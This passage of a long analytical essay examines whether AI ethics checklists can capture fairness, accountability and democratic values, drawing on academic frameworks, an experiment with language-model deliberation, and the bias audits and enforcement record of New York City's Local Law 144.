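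Consulting residents about fairness measures is also difficult. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani and colleagues, 2022) counts more than 21 technical definitions of fairness and cites research in which people without technical training struggled to understand some of them. In some cases, people who better understood the rule that a system should select equal shares of each group liked it less. A city will learn little by asking residents to approve a measure by name, and would do better to show them the two groups of 1,000 households and what happens to the people in each.

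A fairness item can also conflict with an item about another principle. Datta and colleagues point to American credit law, which limits the demographic information lenders can collect about applicants. A lender that holds no data on ethnicity does well on a privacy item but cannot directly compare its error rates between ethnic groups. Guessing people's ethnicity from names and addresses would raise the problem of validity again, because the guesses could put people in the wrong groups.

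### Accountability as a relation

Accountability looks easier to check than fairness because anyone can see whether an organisation has named a responsible person, but a name is little evidence of whether that person has to answer to anybody.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a manager, parliament, court, audit office or journalist. An assessor who uses this definition has to find out who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequences.

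Bovens, a professor of public administration, includes consequences in his definition of accountability because without them an actor is only supplying information. The consequences can be informal, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but is still very effective at getting people redress. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to examine it. Consulting people before launch does not meet it either, because accountability concerns conduct that has already taken place. When a Canadian department publishes its completed questionnaire, it gives a possible forum information to examine, but somebody still has to be able to question the department about it.

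The item "A responsible person is named" can be true and still provide very little accountability. Suppose the benefits office names its head of digital services as responsible for the flagging model. The model wrongly flags a claimant, and her payments stop. The letter she receives doesn't mention a model, so she doesn't know to ask about one. If she does find out and writes to the head of digital services, he has no duty to reply and no power to restore her payments. He can say that caseworkers make the decisions, and her caseworker can say that the system flagged the case. The head of digital services reports to a director, who questions him about the model every three months, but only about its running costs.

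This office has an actor, a forum and possibly consequences, but they concern the wrong conduct. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), an overview of the field, describes responsibility as including explicit obligations defined in advance, and accountability as the obligation to report one's conduct to an authority and justify it. The office has assigned a responsibility, but that doesn't establish whether anyone is accountable to the claimant.

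Later work on algorithms gives affected people a larger role than Bovens's definition, which does not require them to belong to the forum. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), a person harmed by blameworthy conduct is almost always entitled to demand an explanation. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party alongside regulators and the organisations that build or run a system, with courts often settling disputes about harm.

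Even a working forum may not give the claimant a remedy. The director could dismiss the head of digital services while the claimant is still two months behind on her rent. An assessor therefore needs to check remedies separately. This takes more work than checking that a responsible official is named, but it relies on ordinary evidence and is no more subjective. The assessor could take twenty households that the model wrongly flagged and count how many received a notice they could understand, how many reached someone with the power to restore their payments, and how many got their money back.

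More items do not necessarily bring an assessor closer to this evidence. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes 56 criteria for auditing accountability, arranged in a grid with rows for data, model, code and the system as a whole, and columns for development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. The result is a scorecard for the system. Gursoy and Kakadiaris recognise that transparency matters because it serves accountability. A good scorecard would give a regulator or a claimant's lawyer many questions to ask, but it cannot by itself entitle them to answers.

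In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, meaning a set of standards for good conduct, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold an actor to account. An organisation can score well on the standards without being subject to the mechanism.

### Objections to turning principles into items

Selbst and colleagues think much technical work on fairness makes an "abstraction error" by treating fairness as a property of software. They think fairness belongs to social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to leave out everything around it. Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that follow from this error.

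The framing trap is to leave out the people who act on the software's output. In the benefits example, suppose caseworkers review the flags and dismiss half of the false ones in group B, whose families they know, but none in group A. Of the 180 flags left in group B, 160 (89%) are correct, compared with 80% in group A. The deployed system now fails the item on equally reliable flags, even though the model on its own still passes it.

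The portability trap is to reuse a system in a setting its designers did not have in mind, and even a neighbouring court district could be one. The formalism trap is to treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness. American employment law, for instance, has a guideline that compares the selection rates of different groups and sets a threshold of 80% for the ratio between them. A ratio below the threshold only opens the inquiry. The employer can then argue that its test is related to the job, and the applicant can try to show that the employer refused an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative. A checklist item that contains only the 80% threshold leaves out most of this legal argument.

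The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. Judges who see a risk score may give more weight to dangerousness and less to rehabilitation, because only dangerousness is scored. Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that some technology must be the answer. A team that spends months choosing between fairness measures may never ask whether the city should have the model at all.

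These criticisms apply strongly to a checklist that an assessor can complete by looking only at the software, but less to checklists in general. Selbst and colleagues finish with their own list of five considerations, one for each trap, starting with whether a technical solution is appropriate. This list could serve as a short checklist, though each item would take a lot of work to answer. They want designers to document their findings. They also accept that nobody can model an entire society, and suggest including at least one social element, such as an institution, along with the technical ones.

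Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that they will work as well outside medicine. Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting their patients' health, whereas AI developers often have to put their employer's interests first. He also finds AI development short of three things that medicine has: a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and legal and professional penalties for negligence.

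His argument about justification bears most directly on checklists. Widespread agreement on a principle does not carry over to the requirements that someone derives from it, because each step involves a new choice. Everyone in the city may agree that the benefits model should be fair without agreeing that fairness means an equal PPV. A checklist can hide this by printing a contested item under a heading that nobody disputes.

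Mittelstadt also draws on research into codes of ethics, which people often follow "as a 'checklist'" without much reflection. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A broader analysis of workplace research found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes made a difference only when organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

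Mittelstadt may give professional institutions slightly too much credit. Ontario's hospitals had professional norms, licensing and malpractice law, yet their near-perfect compliance figures for the surgical checklist showed little about what happened in operating rooms. His description of the law is also out of date, since the EU's AI Act now imposes duties on some developers and users of AI. But his point about justification does not depend on the law, and I know of no good way to answer it without justifying the steps.

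Some replies accept that principles are vague but try to apply them anyway. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) argues that a company can use its declared principles as a "North Star" for internal audits before it deploys a model. The auditors ask how the system might fall short of each principle and analyse those risks. This is probably easier than fully defining fairness, because people who disagree about what a fair benefits system looks like may still agree that it should not leave honest claimants without rent money.

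Others focus on who should translate the principles into criteria. For defence, where mistakes can be especially grave, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI ethics principles to practices*, propose an independent ethics board, with members from several interested groups, to interpret the principles and specify criteria for developing and deploying AI systems. This addresses Mittelstadt's complaint that developers are left to interpret principles as they see fit. The board's choices could still be controversial, but outsiders would have a specific body to challenge about them.

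Another defence is that principles are useful even before anyone turns them into rules. Doctors once worked in a culture of "doctor knows best", and the principle of respect for patients' autonomy helped to change it. A doctor who believes in that principle will try to make sure that a patient understands an operation, while one who does not may only get the consent form signed. Principles could affect AI developers in the same way, guiding them where no rule applies and making them more willing to follow the rules that exist. This is plausible, and it fits the research on codes, which found effects where the organisation's culture supported the code. For the same reason, it does little to defend a company that publishes principles and changes nothing else.

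The most practical reply is that a checklist can require assessors to justify their choice of measure. Jacobs and Wallach offer some support for this. They prefer the more practical rule that whoever measures a construct should state which meaning they have in mind. Some traditions of measurement instead insist that everyone agree on the meaning first, which would rule out measuring fairness at all.

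For the benefits model, such an item could read: "State which errors do the most harm in this use, which fairness measure you chose and why, and how the system performs on the measures you rejected." The wording could stay the same for every system, but a good answer would depend on the case. The city would have to report the false positive rates of 20% and 5% alongside the reassuring 80%, and explain why it accepted them. A team could still write a weak explanation and mark the item complete, so someone outside the team needs the authority to question the answer and delay the system until the answer improves.

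## Whether democratic values can be listed and checked

Whichever definition of fairness a city chooses for its benefits model, it can look for evidence in its own records of flags, payments and appeals. Those records contain much less about democratic values, most of which concern institutions and relations among citizens. Testing a model's output will not show whether citizens tolerate each other's opinions, whether voters can remove a bad mayor, or whether a few companies control what people read before an election.

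Some effects on democracy also come from many systems together. If one newspaper lets a model choose its front page, readers can buy another paper, but if every newspaper uses the same model, all their readers miss the same stories. No newspaper would discover this by assessing its own use. *Framework for Democratic AI Governance* (Ojanen, Björk and colleagues, 2026) argues that structural effects, such as the concentration of power in a few AI companies, tend to go unnoticed. Ojanen, Björk and colleagues think the EU's AI Act will struggle to address these effects because it regulates specific systems according to their risk.

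Political theorists also disagree about what matters in a democracy. Aggregative theorists think a democracy should combine people's preferences without distorting them. Deliberative theorists care more about whether people give each other reasons, epistemic theorists about whether the public reaches good decisions, and agonistic theorists about keeping conflict and power in the open. Suppose a city uses AI to draft a compromise that 80% of residents accept. A deliberative theorist might ask whether the residents ever discussed it, while an agonistic theorist might suspect that vague wording hid a real conflict.

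Lists of democratic values differ. *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) lists freedom, fraternity, equality, the rule of law and tolerance. Ojanen and colleagues list participation, freedom, equality, knowledge, transparency and the rule of law. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) lists equality, authorisation, participation, conciliation, transformation and collective intelligence. Only equality appears on all three lists, and its meaning varies. Mentxaka and colleagues use it mainly to mean access to rights and opportunities without discrimination, while Lazar and Manuali use it to mean every citizen's equal right to contribute to the decisions that control political power.

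### Three frameworks

Mentxaka and colleagues connect their five principles to the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI through a list of seven risks to democracy, such as unfairness and the erosion of trust. A parallel list has seven contributions AI might make, such as more efficient public services. An assessor describes the case and the people it affects, picks the risks and contributions that apply, looks up the matching requirements, and chooses safeguards and the bodies responsible for them. For example, fake videos of a candidate would count as a risk to public discourse and trust. The safeguards include labels showing where a video came from and cooperation between platforms and the electoral authority.

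The step from risks to requirements is the weakest. One suggested remedy for "undermining democratic principles" is energy-efficient AI that emits less carbon dioxide. It is included because the EU put society and the environment under the same requirement, so a developer could take credit for protecting democracy by using less electricity.

The mapping is also hard to apply consistently, and two assessors could easily end up with different requirements for the same system. In a worked example about AI that helps allocate public services, Mentxaka and colleagues identify two risks, unfairness and power asymmetries. Their general table links these risks to every EU requirement except human agency and oversight. The example, however, includes that requirement and leaves out fairness and accountability, even though its safeguards include bias tests, appeals and independent audits.

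Mentxaka and colleagues do not offer the framework as a compliance checklist, and acknowledge that they have not validated it empirically. Their most useful advice may be that assessors should name a measurable outcome and compare it with the outcome under the existing process, for instance by checking whether a benefits office wrongly refuses more people with AI assistance than it did before.

Ojanen and colleagues wrote their framework for an EU-funded project with the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki. They start with a "pillar" of democracy and look for the stage in an AI system's life at which governments can best protect it. For equality, they recommend standards for training data and tests for bias during development. For the rule of law, they recommend liability rules and competition law once organisations are using the system. They found freedom harder to place, but settled on privacy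 rules for data and early limits on surveillance systems.

The result is a set of policies, including a roadmap for the EU up to 2035, but it does not give an assessor a verdict on a particular system. Ojanen and colleagues urge policymakers to look beyond technical checklists. They also ask who writes the lists. Companies can show that they comply with parts of the AI Act by following technical standards, but AI producers tend to dominate the bodies that write those standards, and civil society has little say.

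*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents a narrower measure, the Democracy Levels framework, which grades how far a company or government has handed its decisions about AI to a democratic process, such as an assembly of randomly chosen citizens.

| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company or government decides alone |
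| 1 | Gives advice on a question that the company or government has chosen |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company or government amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically under set conditions, such as the planned release of a new model |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes, within a system of checks and balances |

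An assessor can usually establish the level from facts such as who has a veto. But the level is a poor guide to the quality of the process. Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 when it rules on individual social media posts, although Meta did not design it to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they only give advice, which puts them at Level 1.

Ovadya and colleagues therefore add 13 dimensions of quality, including whether participants are well informed and whether the company can legally bind itself to the result. The assessor answers questions about each dimension on a "system card" and judges the highest level at which the process deserves trust. Giving the process more power is not always better, because a badly informed assembly could bind a company to a poor decision.

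Some democratic qualities can evidently be listed, as long as the items are about institutions. However, the levels concern how people govern AI, and a democratically governed system can still damage democracy. For example, a citizens' assembly could approve a surveillance system in a binding vote, and the cameras could still scare people away from protests.

### What a tool does for democracy

Warren (2017), in *A Problem-Based Approach to Democratic Theory*, considers debates between rival models of democracy increasingly unproductive because they lead theorists to overemphasize particular features, such as elections or deliberation. He asks instead what problems a political system needs to solve to count as democratic, and suggests three: empowering people to take part, forming collective agendas and wills, and being able to make collective decisions. Voting and deliberating are ways to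 solve these problems, and a political system can combine them with other practices.

Warren was writing about political systems, but other scholars have applied his approach to AI. Ojanen and colleagues cite Noorman and Swierstra, who sort AI's effects by democratic practices such as voting, deliberating, representing and resisting power. An assessor can then ask whether translation software lets people who speak little of the national language take part in a public hearing, which is more manageable than asking whether the software is democratic. The software may not help the city reach a decision, but that hardly counts against it if the council can do so by voting.

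Lazar and Manuali assess large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in a similar way. They reviewed projects that used these models to support democracy and found four uses: summarising what people say, combining opinions into statements that many people support, standing in for individuals by predicting their views, and facilitating discussions. They then considered how each use affects their six values. Authorisation is citizens' control over the people who act on their behalf. Conciliation means getting people with conflicting interests to accept an outcome, and transformation means people change their preferences by engaging with others.

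Much of Lazar and Manuali's argument depends on conciliation, which means giving the losing side reason to accept a decision. People who lose a majority vote can see how they lost, which gives them some reason to accept the result. In one project that used a model to combine opinions, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view of abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". But nobody could inspect how the model got from people's opinions to its statements, so a dissatisfied minority would have less reason to accept them. Lazar and Manuali also object to models that stand in for voters, even if the predictions are accurate, because voters would no longer practise citizenship or change their minds by meeting opponents. They consider using models to facilitate deliberation fairly harmless but doubt that it will achieve much, since deliberation suffers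 more from citizens' reluctance to take part than from a shortage of facilitators.

They conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decision-making but could strengthen the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, argue and hold their leaders to account. They admit there is no sharp line between the two.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, agree with this division but are more optimistic about deliberation. They think models could support discussions among thousands of people by summarising, translating and moderating, whereas a citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 200 members. They propose four principles for such AI, which should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality and inclusiveness, and augment active citizenship without replacing it. They add that transparency is not enough, because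 a manipulative system could be completely open about how it works and still undermine deliberation.

Enríquez and colleagues call their four principles necessary and sufficient for "pro-democratic AI". The claim that they are sufficient is hard to accept, because a discussion platform could satisfy all four and then send its results to a government agency that ignores them.

### Language models that deliberate

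Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports an experiment in which language models held the discussion themselves. Each run had five AI agents and one of 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. The agents rated statements about the topic and ranked policy options at the start and end of each run. In a third of the runs they did nothing in between. In the rest they discussed the topic for two rounds, with either a brief instruction to deliberate or a longer one that asked for reasons, respect and attention to others' arguments. The 11 combinations of models and settings, 12 topics, three versions of the procedure and five repeats made 1,980 runs.

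Flechtner measured the quality of the discussion, the spread of views and the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. The DRI measures whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about the policies, and whether people who disagree about one also disagree about the other. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the statements and another between their policy rankings. Then:

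DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

If two people's correlations are 0.6 for the statements and 0.4 for the policies, the gap is 0.2 and their DRI is 0.6. If both correlations are −0.5, the two people disagree about a great deal, but their DRI is a perfect 1 because they disagree about the policies as much as they disagree about the statements. The index therefore does not reward agreement in itself.

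| Measure | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Increase in DRI | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Spread of views before the discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Spread of views afterwards | 6.8 | 17.6 |

The models' figures for DRI and spread come from runs with the longer instruction. The models discussed the topics about as well as people did, giving reasons and treating each other with respect, but the discussion barely improved their DRI. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement ran from −0.004 to 0.076, so there may have been none. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. On more contested topics, such as Swiss healthcare reform and begging in Uppsala, the DRI fell. Flechtner describes the models' deliberation as "procedurally excellent, epistemically shallow". An assessor who checked only whether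 the models were respectful and gave reasons would have passed their deliberation.

The narrow spread of views is less surprising given that most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions and with random variation in its answers turned off. Groups that mixed models from different companies had a wider spread, about 9.5, but still only half the human figure. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents viewpoints based on the survey answers of real assembly members. This raised the spread to 27.7, well above the human level, but did not improve the DRI. The pilot covered only three topics and two models, so it is weak evidence. The main study used models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and more capable ones have come out since.

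Flechtner proposes all three measures as a minimum test for any system meant to deliberate by itself, but warns that "a metric that hardens into a gate reshapes what counts as good deliberation". If a government bought only systems that raised the DRI by 0.1, developers could train their models to give consistent survey answers, and officials might stop asking what the discussion was for. The DRI does not measure power, or whether participants recognise one another as equals. Flechtner concedes that an aggregative theorist might care less about the quality of reasoning than about whether a system distorts people's preferences.

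These results count against letting models deliberate in place of citizens, but are less relevant to models that help citizens deliberate. Flechtner accepts uses such as translation and summaries, as long as people treat the output as material for their own reasoning.

### One summary, two uses

Suppose a city proposes to close a main street to cars and receives 4,000 comments. Of these, 3,000 support the plan, mostly because the writers want cleaner air, and 960 oppose it, mostly because the writers would lose parking. The other 40 come from patients at a kidney clinic on the street, who say that after treatment they are too weak to walk to the nearest place a car could pick them up. A language model produces a two-page summary that covers clean air and parking accurately but leaves out the clinic.

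A resident who wants to follow the debate reads the two-page summary on the city's website, which also has all the comments. The officials who will decide on the plan read the same summary but none of the comments.

A general checklist might cover whether the city labels the summary as AI-generated, removes personal data, checks a sample of comments against the summary, offers translations and names a responsible official. The city could tick all five items for both uses. Even the sample check might miss the patients' comments, because a random sample of 100 comments would include none of theirs more than a third of the time.

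The frameworks for democratic values do somewhat better. Mentxaka and colleagues would have the assessor describe each use first. The resident's use would probably count as contributing to an informed citizenry, and the officials' use as contributing to evidence-based policymaking in a way that risks undermining democratic principles. For that risk, however, their table lists transparency and societal wellbeing but omits human oversight and accountability, which matter most when officials rely on a summary. On the Democracy Levels, the consultation stays at Level 1 whether or not the summary mentions the clinic, because the comments only inform the officials. The system card might reveal the problem, since one of its questions is whether the process draws on information from the people most affected.

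Lazar and Manuali's values make the difference between the two uses clearer:

| Value | The resident follows the debate | The officials decide from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | She can still find the patients' comments on the website | The patients' objection has no chance of affecting the decision |
| Authorisation | She has no power over the street | The officials cannot explain why they overruled an objection they never read |
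| Conciliation | Nobody has to accept an outcome because of what she read | The patients have a good reason to reject the decision as unfair |
| Collective intelligence | She knows more than she did before | The officials may miss a simple solution, such as letting cars through to the clinic |

If the city labels the summary and links to the comments, the resident's use of it is acceptable but the officials' use is not, even though the summary has the same fault in both cases. The resident can look further and has nothing to decide, whereas the officials might close the street based on the two-page summary.

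Other verdicts stay the same. If the model invents a comment or reveals a patient's name, it fails in both uses. Political slant could do more harm among residents, because a slanted summary that 50,000 people read before a local referendum might matter more than one that six officials read.

There is some evidence that models make this kind of mistake. Lazar and Manuali cite researchers who used language models to analyse public comments for a US government agency and found that the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. They also cite research suggesting that models summarise common points better than rare but important ones. This work dates from 2023 and 2024, and newer models probably make fewer such errors, but Enríquez and colleagues still consider it difficult to preserve minority views in AI summaries.

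People who summarise comments also miss things. Lazar and Manuali would hold models to a higher standard, partly because nobody can hold a model accountable and partly because one model can repeat the same bias in many cases. The second reason is more convincing, since officials remain accountable for their decision whether a model or a careless aide wrote the summary. If the realistic alternative is two clerks skimming the first 500 comments, the model may represent the public better.

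Lazar and Manuali think summaries of public consultations could work well for governments once people know what a good summary requires. In this case, the officials' use of the summary might become acceptable if staff searched separately for comments that report serious harm, the officials read those comments in full, and the city published the summary early enough for the patients to point out what was missing.

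### Who names the purpose

A city could manipulate a test that depends on purpose more easily than a fixed list. If it declares that the summary is only meant to help residents follow the debate, it gets the more lenient verdict, even though a busy official may still read the same two pages the night before the decision. If it instead declares that the purpose is to process comments quickly, a summary that takes four minutes looks excellent. Whoever names the purpose strongly influences which failures count, and that is often the organisation that wants to use the system.

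The same difficulty arises at Level 1 of the Democracy Levels, where the company or government chooses the question. A company could ask a citizens' assembly how its chatbot should discuss elections without asking whether it should discuss them at all.

An assessor could judge a system by its actual use instead of its declared use. This would mean asking the officials what they read and checking who opened which documents. Canadian departments already have to review their published assessments when a system's functions or scope change, and a city could treat a new group of readers as such a change.

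Another option is to consider every democratic function, including those the city did not mention. Lazar and Manuali apply all six values to each project, whatever its developers intended. Warren's three problems belong to the political system, so a city cannot remove one by declaring that its software has a different purpose. A summary that leaves out what 40 patients said still fails to include them, even if it is fast. The people affected could also help to name the purpose, though they may disagree among themselves.

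These answers work better against a misleading purpose than against an honest disagreement about what a consultation is for. An official with an aggregative view may treat the comments as a count. The summary is then adequate, because 75% of the comments support the plan and the patients' comments are only 1% of the total. An official with a deliberative view is looking for reasons, and the patients have given one that nobody else mentioned. The deliberative view suits a consultation better, since people choose whether to comment and those who do may not be typical of the city. In a referendum, the count would decide. The city should say before the comments arrive whether it will count them or look for reasons in them.

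## What happened when AI checklists were used

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain software to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants about the software. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

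The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must at least test for unequal effects on groups such as women or Black applicants. An auditor could satisfy this definition with an open-ended study of how an employer hires. However, the city's detailed rules require the same set of figures for every tool and every job, and most audits contain little else, so the audit is in effect a numerical checklist.

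### The impact ratio

The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

In American employment law, the 80% guideline is known as the four-fifths rule, and a ratio below it opens an inquiry. The women's ratio in this example just meets the guideline. If the software advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78.

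Now suppose another 25 people apply without stating their sex. The auditor reports how many there are but leaves them out of the calculation, so the published ratio is still 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, work out how misleading such a figure could be. They assume that all the unknown applicants belong to one group and hold the other groups' selection rates fixed. If a group has *s* selected applicants out of *n*, and *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate lies between s/(n+x) and (s+x)/(n+x). For the women, with the men's rate held at 0.5, this gives:

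| The 25 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| All women, none of whom advance | 40/125 = 0.32 | 0.64 |
| All women, all of whom advance | 65/125 = 0.52 | 1.04 |

The published 0.8 could therefore reflect anything from a serious disadvantage for women to a slight advantage. Both extremes are unlikely. An auditor could narrow the range by reporting how many of the 25 advanced, but the law does not require that.

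### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits that employers, software vendors and auditors had posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

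The 53% is less alarming given that a single audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some of them for very small groups. Among the 386 ratios in an earlier, smaller collection of reports, 96% were above 0.8. This is compatible with the 53%, because an audit with 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, has a 56% chance of containing at least one below 0.8. Of the sets of results with a low ratio, 41% showed the expected pattern, in which the software selected a non-white group at less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The rest showed no clear trend.

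Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range for each ratio and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, assuming the worst case for every group. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

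The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may describe other employers' hiring. Suppose two employers each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. At the first, the tool advances 50 men and 30 women, and at the second, 30 men and 50 women. The impact ratio is 0.6 for women at the first employer and for men at the second, but the pooled ratio is 1 for both groups, because 80 of the 200 men and 80 of the 200 women advanced. Both employers could post the pooled result. An employer could also rely on an audit that contains none of its own data, and readers usually cannot tell when this has happened. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that the audits JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same underlying analysis.

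When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, as they did in 16% of the reports. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to show equal treatment whatever the tool does.

For tools that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group scoring above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio among those invited is 0.33. The published ratio of 1 would be accurate but would have poor construct validity, because the employer does not use the median to choose whom to interview. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study with a similar conclusion, that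 hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role.

Auditors interpreted even a simple formula differently. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1. This was generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the comparison group.

The fixed format did have one clear benefit, because Gerchick and colleagues could not have compared tools from 22 vendors without a law that made everyone report the same figures. Before the law, outsiders had almost nothing to criticise. But the city keeps no public collection of audits, and some employers overwrote the old audit when they posted a new one.

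### A duty to publish without a pass mark

Local Law 144 requires employers to post their tools' impact ratios, but it does not set a minimum ratio or require employers to do anything about a low one. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 complies with this law, though it may be breaking others. Some auditors issued their own verdicts. One said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

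Publishing the audits was supposed to let job seekers avoid employers with bad results and push vendors to improve their tools to keep customers. This only works if job seekers can find the audits. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

Outsiders cannot tell how many of the others broke the law. Some may not use such software, and others may have decided that the law does not cover the way they use it. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one might need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules apply, and the law gives applicants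 no formal way to challenge that decision.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit with a low ratio could help the people bringing it.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using the tools altogether, although the city had not yet brought any enforcement action. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish the impact ratios of their human recruiters.

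Illinois regulates more directly. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An Illinois employer therefore cannot meet its duties just by publishing figures.

### Enforcement in New York

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account. (The same Comptroller had found earlier in 2025 that the state's own agencies lacked an effective framework for governing AI, as City & State (2026) reports.)

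The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The very small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

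The department had also examined the audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison leaves out employers that published nothing. DLA Piper adds that the department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

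The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to record complaints properly, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations no one has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts many of these bias audits and could gain business from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

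The department rarely took enforcement action during the period the Comptroller reviewed, and it did not check whether companies had fixed the problems. It has since become more active in general. Its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the city has given the department more money, staff and technical expertise. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws against technology companies in a speech shortly before a City Council hearing in October 2026. More staff could bring more employers into compliance, but employers will still have the same duty to publish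 the same figures.

### Ethics questions in language research

A very different checklist, used by leading conferences on language technology, has produced far more data. Researchers who submit papers answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to 23 questions about responsible research. These cover the work's limitations and risks, its data and experiments, the treatment of human participants and the use of AI assistants. Five questions introduce a topic and 18 go into detail. A "yes" to a detailed question should come with a reference to the relevant part of the paper, and a "no" usually needs an explanation.

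One of these conferences, EMNLP 2025, published the checklists of its accepted papers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analyses 3,214 of these checklists, which contain 73,922 responses. Jinnath and Zhao used a language model to extract the answers and found three errors when they checked 71 papers by hand.

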